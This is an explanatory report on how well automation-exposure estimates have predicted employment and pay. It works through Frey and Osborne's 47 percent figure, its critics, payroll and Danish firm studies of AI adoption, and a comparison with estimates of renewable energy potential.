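An f of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and an f of 2 gives 88 percent. Frey and Osborne counted workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent as at high risk, which came to 47 percent of employment. Another 19 percent was at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

The classifier was trained on half of the labels and tested on the other half. It scored 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but that doesn't make them correct. If the experts were wrong about taxi drivers, the classifier would repeat the mistake for every job with similar ratings.

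In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) argue that some of the labels were wrong. Accountants, for example, interview staff and advise managers, and 2013 software probably could not have done either. The classifier also tended to give higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more manual dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle.

The total also depends heavily on the cutoff. When Coelli and Borland recalculated it with slightly different employment data, 64 percent of workers were at high risk with a cutoff of 50 percent, 48 percent with the original cutoff of 70 percent, and 31 percent with a cutoff of 90 percent. There is no evidence for choosing any one of these cutoffs over the others.

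### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Between 2013 and 2018, US employment grew about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest, according to Coelli and Borland. At those rates, the high-risk group's share of employment fell from 48.3 to 47.5 percent. Employment in one high-risk occupation, personal care aides, nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

The difference in growth between occupations above and below the 70 percent cutoff could have been due to chance. The full probabilities predicted growth better. On average, an occupation with a probability of 100 percent grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of zero, a statistically significant difference. But the probabilities explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

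Job growth was better predicted by an older classification, which labor economists have used since 2003 to sort jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mental or manual. These four categories explained 8.2 percent of the variation, and adding Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities raised that only to 8.4 percent. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew about 1 percent, while each of the other categories grew 11 or 12 percent. The probabilities ranked jobs roughly correctly, but mainly because they were high for routine office work, which economists already expected to lag.

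The ranking was somewhat more accurate abroad. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, studied 21 of its members in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*. Over about a decade, employment grew 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. But countries with more high-risk work in 2012 had faster employment growth afterward. A score that ranks occupations within a country may therefore fail to rank countries, because population growth and the business cycle can easily affect total employment more than automation does.

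### From 47 percent to 9

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. They used the same 70 percent cutoff but scored individual workers instead of whole occupations. Their data came from an international survey that asked workers about tasks such as selling, working with their hands or trying to influence people. They estimated how these tasks, along with characteristics such as education and firm size, related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then used that relationship to predict a probability for each worker.

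Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, so they counted every one of them as at high risk. But Arntz and colleagues considered group work and face-to-face contact hard to automate, and only 24 percent of the clerks worked without either. Among retail salespeople, whose probability of automation was 92 percent, the share was 4 percent.

The 9 percent estimate uses the same expert labels, so it isn't independent evidence of what machines can do. The survey data may also have made it too low. Suppose two occupations of equal size have automation probabilities of 95 and 35 percent. With a 70 percent cutoff, half of the workers count as high-risk. If a survey combines the two occupations and everyone gets the average of 65 percent, nobody counts as high-risk, although the average risk is unchanged.

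The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, and Coelli and Borland think averaging within such broad groups explains most of the drop from 47 to 9 percent. But a later estimate with a finer list of occupations still put only 10 percent of US jobs at high risk, so averaging may not be the main reason. The 47 and 9 percent estimates rest on the same judgments about technology but differ fivefold, which is a good reason not to treat either as a measurement.

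Both totals also count only jobs that machines could take over almost entirely. An occupation with a 20 percent probability of automation could still lose a third of its workers if software saved a third of the labor. The share of jobs at high risk therefore does not predict how many jobs will be lost, and losses could exceed it.

### Jobs that could move abroad

A few years earlier, the economist Alan Blinder had made a similar estimate for offshoring. He calculated that companies could move 22 to 29 percent of US jobs abroad within a decade or two, but did not predict how many they would move. According to *The Future of Employment*, Blinder read each occupation's O*NET description and gave it an admittedly subjective score. Purely mechanical rankings had produced odd results, with some putting lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad and data entry keyers among the hardest.

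Blinder and Alan Krueger later surveyed workers and again concluded that about a quarter of jobs could be moved abroad. The survey supported the estimate of how many jobs could move but did not show whether they were moving. In 2019, Adam Ozimek, an economist at the freelancing company Upwork, checked what had happened to the jobs on Blinder's list. Most of the office work was still in the United States, though more people were doing it from home. Upwork profits from remote work, but ordinary employment statistics clearly show no mass departure.

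Two occupations near the top of Blinder's list, computer programmers and telemarketers, did shrink sharply. Between 2008 and 2018, employment fell 41 percent for programmers and 51 percent for telemarketers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had projected declines of only 3 and 11 percent. These figures do not show how many of the jobs went abroad, and they may partly reflect changes in how the government classifies occupations. Still, Blinder's ranking gave a warning about both occupations, even though the total never materialized.

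### Do several scores work better than one?

Employment growth can hide job losses if employers dismiss some workers and hire others. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used claims for unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupational group in each state and month, they calculated

unemployment risk = people claiming benefits ÷ (people claiming benefits + people employed)

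If 950 construction workers in a state have jobs and 50 are claiming benefits, their unemployment risk is 5 percent. This risk often moves differently from employment. In Nebraska, for example, computer workers' share of employment and their unemployment risk both rose.

Frank and colleagues tested scores ranging from measures of routine work published in 2011 to the language-model ratings of 2023. The scores agreed poorly. On average, one score explained 11 percent of the variation in another, and some were negatively correlated. For instance, occupations that ranked high on a 2011 measure of computer use tended to rank low on a later, patent-based measure of exposure to software.

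No single score predicted unemployment risk well:

| Scores used | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---:|
| Frey and Osborne | 0.1% |
| Computer use (2011) | 1.3% |
| Arntz and colleagues | 10.7% |
| All scores combined | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state and time of year, without the scores | 57.4% |
| The same, with the scores | 75.5% |

For the combined results, they used a form of regression that weights each score separately and can drop a score by setting its weight to zero. They interpret the 18-percentage-point improvement in the last row as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

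The weights make that interpretation doubtful. In the full model, Frey and Osborne's score and the 2023 language-model score both have negative weights, so workers they rate as more exposed were, other things equal, less likely to be claiming benefits. The combination therefore works partly by reversing some of the rankings it includes. And because there are only about two dozen broad occupational groups, a dozen scores can reproduce many differences between them, whatever the cause.

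The result helps predict where unemployment will be high and is a good reason not to rely on a single score. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the unemployment. It also can't show whether the 2023 ratings predict the effects of chatbots, because the data end two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Film labs and truck drivers

Frey and Osborne said that high-risk jobs could be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." Counted from 2013, that period ends between 2023 and 2033, so the later deadline has not passed. They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, in which the jobs most likely to be automated go first and a second wave follows after a lull. But a probability doesn't provide a date, since a job could be almost certain to disappear but not until 2060. Coelli and Borland add that the lull probably came from the method,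 because the classifier tends to push probabilities toward zero or one and about half of the 70 training labels were ones.

*The Future of Employment* placed transport jobs in the first wave of automation and called forklifts and farm vehicles "imminently automatable," but US employment of forklift and similar operators was about the same in 2018 as in 2008. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) reports that the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023, and that self-driving trucks had not yet meaningfully affected employment.

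The predicted order of automation was also partly wrong. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades. AI can now produce illustrations, compose music and prove new theorems, while restaurants still employ dishwashers, whose job the experts labeled fully automatable in 2013.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had more success with the people who develop and print photographs. In the mid-2000s it projected that their employment would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, although past employment data did not yet show a decline. It got the timing roughly right because it looked at what customers were buying as well as what the technology could do, and saw that digital cameras were already replacing film. But employment fell much further than projected, by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800, and by 2023 only 9,200 of these jobs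 were left.

A prediction of job losses can also be tested too early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiled a list of 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk, including customer service representatives. Employment of these representatives grew 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, almost five times as fast as employment overall, so the warning looked wrong in 2018. By 2025, however, their number was about 12 percent below its 2019 level. The decline could have causes other than automation, but it shows that ten years of growth were not enough to rule the warning out.

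### Was 47 percent a forecast?

Frey and Osborne's defense is that they measured which jobs were susceptible to automation and, in their words, "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They also listed factors they had left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. On this reading, growth in the high-risk jobs does not refute the 47 percent figure, because it estimates only what is technically possible.

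But elsewhere *The Future of Employment* goes further, describing high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and stating that most workers in transport, office support and production are likely to be replaced in the first wave. Readers who took this as a forecast got the dates and the word "likely" from the paper itself.

The defense is also weak because, for some occupations, the 47 percent estimate overstated even what technology could do at the time. The experts had to say whether state-of-the-art equipment in 2013 could do the whole job. They labeled taxi drivers automatable, although no car could then have replaced one on ordinary streets in all conditions. Estimates of wind potential, by contrast, assumed turbines that already worked. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the label was premature but not absurd.

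Other researchers soon applied the probabilities to other countries. Arntz and colleagues cite estimates that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland, 59 percent in Germany and between 45 and more than 60 percent across Europe were at risk of automation. These studies assumed that an occupation involves the same work in every country. The World Bank used the probabilities for 40 developing countries, where lower wages give employers less reason to replace workers.

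In an article on automation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics misread Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure as a prediction that the United States would have 47 percent fewer jobs after two decades. For that to happen, total employment would have to fall by about 27 percent each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 9 percent of US jobs were in occupations that shrank by at least 25 percent a decade.

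The same defense is stronger for the 2023 language-model ratings, which gave no dates and covered time saved on tasks, not the replacement of whole jobs.

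## What has happened to employment and pay in exposed jobs?

In payroll records covering millions of US workers, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has grown since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but more slowly than in other jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in these jobs has fallen. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall is due to AI, and their findings on pay conflict.

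### Fewer young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which processes payrolls for US companies that employ more than 26 million people in total. They followed a fixed set of these companies, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their 2023 β ratings and compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

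Employment in the whole sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

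Young workers in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month. About 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. The 21 percent shortfall among these workers therefore equals about 0.9 percent of all jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21), even if AI caused all of it.

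Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, so layoff counts would not show most of this change. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

In customer service, employment has fallen among representatives aged 22 to 30 and grown among older ones. The dashboard's October 2026 update shows that young workers' losses in exposed jobs have deepened, and there are faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year among young women since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.5 percent among young men. Young women's employment also grew more slowly than young men's in the least exposed jobs, so AI probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

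*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reported a 16 percent relative decline. That figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each company, so it is not comparable with the newer 19 percent figure, which uses a simpler measure. By the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

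The best evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude (automation) from those where they mostly work with it (augmentation). Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among the youngest workers. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The declines were also steepest in the states that use Claude most. But those states may have had other problems, such as a slump in technology hiring, and tasks that are easy to hand over to Claude may also be easy to send abroad.

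### Interest rates, the pandemic and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage hiring, so they could have caused a decline that looks like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. They also compared the most and least exposed fifths again after adjusting for several differences between occupations:

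| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them is based on rate changes before 2020, mainly reflects industries that produce goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old.

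Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates would look like an effect of AI. But adjusting for education could also remove some of AI's real effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as a range. A weak graduate market can't be the whole explanation, because young workers' employment also fell in exposed occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees.

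One objection is that companies hired too many office workers during the pandemic and later corrected the mistake. By mid-2020, the employment of young workers in exposed jobs, relative to that of young workers in the least exposed jobs, was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It had returned to that level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points. If companies were only correcting their overhiring, the decline should have stopped sooner. Excluding computer occupations or technology companies also changes the results little. But companies might still hire less than usual for years if the people they hired in the boom stay longer than expected.

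The gap began to open soon after ChatGPT's release, when very few firms were using AI, so it is hard to explain by AI alone. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adjusts for each company's overall employment and finds that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. It concludes that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The 19 percent figure includes that earlier decline, so it overstates AI's effect.

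The estimates that adjust for company-wide changes have also become less stable. When the researchers improved how they assign occupations to workers, these estimates moved more than the simple comparison, which hardly changed. They still point to a decline, but how precise they are depends on which companies are in the sample.

### Does the gap appear in national data?

The companies in the ADP sample are larger than average and have unusually many exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

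The two sources agree well for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. But in education, health care and public administration, the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than the least exposed ones, while the payroll data show them growing 7 points slower. This difference may arise partly because some young people found exposed jobs at hospitals, schools or agencies outside the ADP sample, and partly because the Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024.

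Unemployment among recent graduates has not jumped either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses another government survey to examine June to August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

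Unemployment can stay flat while hiring into exposed jobs slows, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. Massenkoff and McCrory also found flat unemployment alongside slower hiring into exposed jobs.

### Two answers from Denmark

Danish researchers can link surveys of AI use to official pay and employment records, which lets them compare workers and firms that use AI with those that don't. Two teams have done this and found very different results.

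Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Earnings and hours barely changed in either comparison, and the results rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for daily users. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

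*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), from Denmark's central bank, studied firms that first used AI in 2023. It estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far employment later departed from that trend. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, adopters' employment was 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025.

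| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Adopters | Chatbot users, and workplaces that encourage chatbots | Firms that first used AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Similar workers and workplaces | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
| Jobs covered | 11 exposed occupations | All jobs at the firms |

A firm can fall below its earlier growth path and still be growing. For example, a firm that had 40 employees when it adopted AI at the start of 2023, and was growing 5 percent a year, would be expected to have about 46 three years later. If it is 11 percent below that, it has about 41, one more than when it adopted AI.

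The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment was about 15 percent below trend. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, though they moved workers from exposed to less exposed occupations. Across adopters of all sizes, employment was about 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others. The small firms hired fewer people, especially young graduates, but did not lay off more.

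The two results are easier to reconcile for individual workers than for workplaces. If a firm leaves two vacancies unfilled, its current employees can keep the same hours and pay. A study of chatbot users would then find no effect, even though the firm hired two fewer people.

The choice of comparison group probably affects the workplace results. About 40 percent of workers in the exposed occupations had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, so comparing a workplace that uses AI a lot with one that uses it somewhat less could hide an effect on both. Bonin and colleagues drew a sharper contrast, between early adopters and firms that reported no AI use. They also had another year of records, during which the gap nearly doubled. Firm size may also contribute, since the effect was limited to small firms. Even so, the gap in the central bank's study was already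 6 percent two years after adoption, so these differences may not fully explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect.

The 11 percent estimate depends on a trend from only two years, during the recovery from the pandemic. If adopters had been growing unusually fast in those years, a return to normal growth would look like an effect of AI. The comparison with other firms corrects for a slowdown that both groups shared, but not for one that affected adopters more. Expecting weak sales might also lead an owner both to buy AI and to stop hiring. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Their earlier estimate, from June, was about 8 percent over two years, or about 14 percent when they reweighted the other firms to resemble adopters (*Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026).

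The effect hardly appears in Denmark's total employment because the affected firms are few and small. Only 15 percent of the surveyed firms used AI in 2023. If small early adopters employed, for example, 4 percent of Danish workers, a 15 percent shortfall at those firms would equal 0.6 percent of national employment. The effect would be smaller if other firms hired the people they turned away, as Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, suggested had happened, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

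If non-adopters hire the workers that adopters don't, the gap between the two groups also overstates the jobs lost. If an adopter hires ten fewer people than it otherwise would have, and a non-adopter takes on those ten as extra staff, the comparison shows a difference of 20 jobs even though total employment is unchanged.

The central bank's data also provide a rough check on studies that use exposure alone. Exposed industries in Denmark have lost employment relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this to adoption. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI. This calculation could miss some of AI's effect, for instance if adopters take customers from other firms. But if the US economy is similar, comparing exposed jobs with other jobs could overstate AI's effect several times over.

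Results from elsewhere in Europe fall between those of the two Danish studies. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations, while firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To separate AI's effects from those of other differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms. They found that AI raised productivity by 4 percent without reducing employment. This method works only if the American adoption rates are unrelated to anything else that affected the European firms' productivity or employment.

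### Finding and changing jobs

Weaker hiring should also make it harder for people in exposed jobs to find work or change employers. Ahn and Carollo (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, using the US government's monthly household survey. They grouped workers by their occupation's exposure and their industry's AI adoption, which they measured as the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills. About a quarter of the labor force is above average on both, including many software developers, lawyers and accountants.

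Since late 2022, unemployed people in this group have become less likely to find a job in a given month, and employed people in it have become less likely to change employers. Both rates fell more than they did for other workers, while the rate of job loss changed by about the same amount in every group. The group still has lower unemployment than workers with little exposure, but its unemployment rate has risen more.

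A fall in hiring can raise unemployment without a single extra layoff. If s is the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one, unemployment settles at

s ÷ (s + f)

With a separation rate of 1 percent and a job-finding rate of 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If the job-finding rate drops to 22 percent, unemployment rises to 4.3 percent. Ahn and Carollo used this relationship to estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the level that remains after short-term ups and downs, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since chatbots arrived. They call the estimate highly uncertain.

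Job advertisements are an indirect measure of AI use. A company that buys a customer service chatbot may never advertise for AI skills, and some advertisements mention AI only because the employer uses it to screen applicants. Differences between groups may also have other causes, such as uncertainty about the economy. Ahn and Carollo report that job finding and job switching have recently begun to recover among the most affected workers, but the payroll data show no such recovery for the youngest workers in exposed jobs.

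### What employers report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, more than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their own firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, which would amount to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a larger cut of 1.2 percent, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026).

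The Census Bureau has twice asked American businesses how AI affected their total employment over the past six months. Tabarrok gives the answers:

| Effect on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Tabarrok treats these as the answers of firms that use AI. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* likewise reports that nearly all adopters saw no change in the first round. The results are similar for small and large firms. The second round closed on February 8, 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), so its results don't reflect models released since then.

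The table counts firms rather than jobs, and the survey question is better at detecting dismissals than slower hiring. The owner of the Danish firm with 41 employees instead of 46 could truthfully answer that its employment had not fallen, and might never have attributed the difference to AI. The survey is good evidence against large, sudden cuts in most firms by early 2026, but it cannot rule out a gradual decline in hiring.

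### Why the results on pay conflict

In the ADP data, base pay has grown at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs, although one would expect pay to suffer where employers want fewer workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young people shows no clear relationship with exposure, while for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. The data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

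The Danish studies also found no average effect on pay. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for people who used chatbots and changed occupation than for other employed workers, but Humlum and Vestergaard found too few of these people to affect the average. AI may have helped them qualify for better jobs, or ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change occupation.

Ahn and Carollo found that U.S. workers in exposed jobs used to get faster pay growth than other workers, but that this advantage has narrowed since 2022. Aldasoro and colleagues, by contrast, found higher wages at European firms that adopted AI.

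These results need not contradict one another, because Ahn and Carollo compared kinds of workers across the whole economy, while the European researchers compared firms. If AI reduces demand for bookkeepers, every firm may be able to hire them for less, whether or not it uses AI. Wages would then fall together at firms that use AI and firms that don't, and a comparison between the two would show no effect. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

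Average pay can also change because the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm has 20 junior employees who earn $50,000 and 80 senior ones who earn $100,000, for an average of $90,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave and their number falls to ten, the average rises to about $94,400 without anyone getting a raise. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at new recruits and at people who stayed in their jobs.

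In theory, pay could rise or fall. Autor and Thompson argue that it depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If AI answers the simple questions and leaves customer service representatives the difficult complaints, the job needs more skill, so it may pay better but employ fewer people. If AI handles the difficult complaints instead, more people can do the remaining work, so the job may employ more people at lower pay.

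### How an exposed job can gain workers

AI can increase employment in an exposed job if it makes the work cheap enough that customers buy much more of it. For example, a translation agency might charge $400 to translate a manual, which covers ten hours of work at $30 an hour and $100 in other costs. If AI cuts the time to seven hours and costs $10 per manual, the price falls to $320 when the agency passes on the whole saving.

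| | Before AI | With AI, weak demand | With AI, strong demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hours per manual | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Price | $400 | $320 | $320 |
| Manuals translated | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Total hours of work | 10,000 | 8,400 | 10,500 |

Both cases with AI have the same exposure and save the same labor per manual, but translators' hours fall by 16 percent in one and rise by 5 percent in the other. To keep everyone employed, orders have to grow by 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7) after a price cut of only 20 percent. Orders might grow that much if most manuals currently go untranslated, but they won't if nearly all the manuals that need translation already get it, or if the agency leaves the price at $400 and keeps the saving as profit.

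The agency could also win the extra orders from competitors. It would then employ more people while translators elsewhere lost work, so job growth at firms that use AI does not show that an occupation is growing. Price affects demand even less in customer service, because callers rarely pay for the call.

Some of the new demand may go to companies founded after AI arrived. Most of the evidence on jobs comes from firms that were already operating, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. The effect on hiring by new businesses is hard to measure so far. In one of the paper's comparisons between industries, the estimated gain in jobs at newly opened workplaces since late 2022 was 5.7 percent of 2019 employment, with a standard error of the same size, so the true gain could easily be zero or twice as large.

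## Where does the comparison with renewable energy hold, and where does it fail?

AI exposure scores, like estimates of renewable energy's technical potential, leave out what the technology costs and how soon anyone will use it. Their results are less comparable, because AI's abilities change within months, no instrument can measure exposure, and saving labor is not the same as eliminating jobs.

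| Rung of the ladder | Renewable energy | AI and work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical potential: unit | Megawatt-hours a year | Share of an occupation's tasks |
| Technical potential: exclusions | Parks, cities, steep slopes, land near houses | Tasks that AI cannot do in half the time, including most physical work |
| Economic potential: how cost enters | Analysts compare cost and revenue at each site | Usually not at all; a few studies compare AI's cost with pay or infer it from who uses AI |
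| Realizable potential: how time enters | A stated year and a limit on yearly growth | Usually only through the date of the ratings |
| Outcome: how analysts check it | Meters at power plants | Surveys, records of AI use, later employment data |

Many energy studies also stop at technical potential. McKenna and colleagues found that most wind assessments describe a single moment and that analysts often misuse the names for the different potentials. But other energy analysts have often estimated the potentials that come after it, such as economic potential, and few people have made similar estimates for AI. Lee and colleagues come fairly close with four layers of exposure: what AI is capable of, what existing tools make available, what people use it for, and what they have delegated to it. But all four layers describe the present, and none includes a cost.

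### A year, a cost curve and a limit on growth

Exposure studies usually lack a target year. The date of the 2023 ratings refers only to the AI that the raters had in mind.

They also lack a cost curve. NREL's *United States Utility-Scale PV Supply Curves 2024* combines maps of where developers could put solar panels with costs from a standard dataset, the Annual Technology Baseline. A similar curve for an occupation would rank its exposed tasks by what AI costs for each hour of labor it saves. Here is an invented one for customer service, in which 10 percent of the hours are not exposed:

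| Task | Share of hours | AI cost per hour of labor saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine questions | 30% | $4 |
| Writing up contacts | 10% | $6 |
| Refunds and billing | 20% | $15 |
| Complaints | 30% | $40 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists the median pay of customer service representatives as $44,770 in 2025, or about $21.50 an hour. At that wage, the first three tasks, which make up two-thirds of the exposed work, are worth automating. An employer who pays $10 an hour at an offshore call center would automate only the first two, or 44 percent of the exposed work, even though exposure is 90 percent in both places.

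Factories, installation crews and planning offices limit how fast wind power can grow each year, but AI software has no obvious equivalent. In a 2024 press release listed in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Any limit on AI's growth therefore depends more on how many employers are ready to switch than on how fast each one can.

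*Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares two possible speeds of AI adoption across the whole economy. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast one. In the paper's model, faster adoption makes more displaced workers wait for retraining, and some of them leave the labor force for good. The speed of adoption can therefore change how much workers are harmed, even if AI ends up doing the same amount of work.

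### Which differences make overstatement more likely?

Solar and wind potential can far exceed demand. *Could Britain's energy demand be met entirely by wind and solar* (2023) estimates that Great Britain could practically generate 2,896 terawatt-hours a year from the two, almost ten times the electricity it needs now. Exposure cannot exceed 100 percent of the tasks people already do. If a job's exposure is 90 percent and AI saves 5 percent of the labor, exposure overstates the savings 18-fold. By comparison, NREL's 2012 estimate of potential generation from large solar plants was more than 900 times what all US solar panels generated in 2024. The cap on exposure makes an enormous overstatement less likely, but it also makes exposure easier to mistake for a forecast. A reader might well expect AI to do 90 percent of a job, while nobody expects a country to use ten times as much electricity.

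The ceiling on what AI can do also rises much faster than the ceiling for renewable energy. When Lund and colleagues wrote, the Epoch AI index of model performance they use had risen about 26 percent since the 2023 ratings. That percentage does not convert into a share of tasks, but the improvement makes old scores less likely to overstate what AI can do. If employers use AI for only a third of the work it could profitably do, making more work exposed has little effect on jobs at first. Better models affect jobs sooner if they also save more labor on the tasks where employers already use AI.

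A wind farm needs permits and years of construction, but its customers can then use the power without changing anything. A company can switch on an AI system in a day, but it saves no labor until it changes who does what. It can also cancel its subscription next month, while a turbine stays up for decades. Over three years, the need to reorganize probably delays AI more than the lack of construction speeds it up, which makes exposure studies more likely to overstate near-term effects on jobs. Call centers may be an exception, because a company can send some of its calls to software and leave the rest of its work unchanged.

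Exposure ratings also depend on judgment, unlike electricity output. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested how well AI models judge AI's work. Workers with experience in the relevant occupations had found 61.1 percent of AI responses to workplace tasks acceptable without edits. AI judges accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 percent of the same responses, depending on the model and how the researchers set it up.

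Most of the judges still ranked the responses better than chance. In an example from the paper, a worker gives five case summaries scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 is good enough to use. An AI judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, but the worker would use three summaries and the judge would use none. Exposure raters estimate time saved instead, but they can also get the order right and the level wrong. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) puts the share of work that AI agents could take on at 35.3 percent with one Claude model as the rater and 51.4 percent with another, although the two largely agreed on individual tasks.

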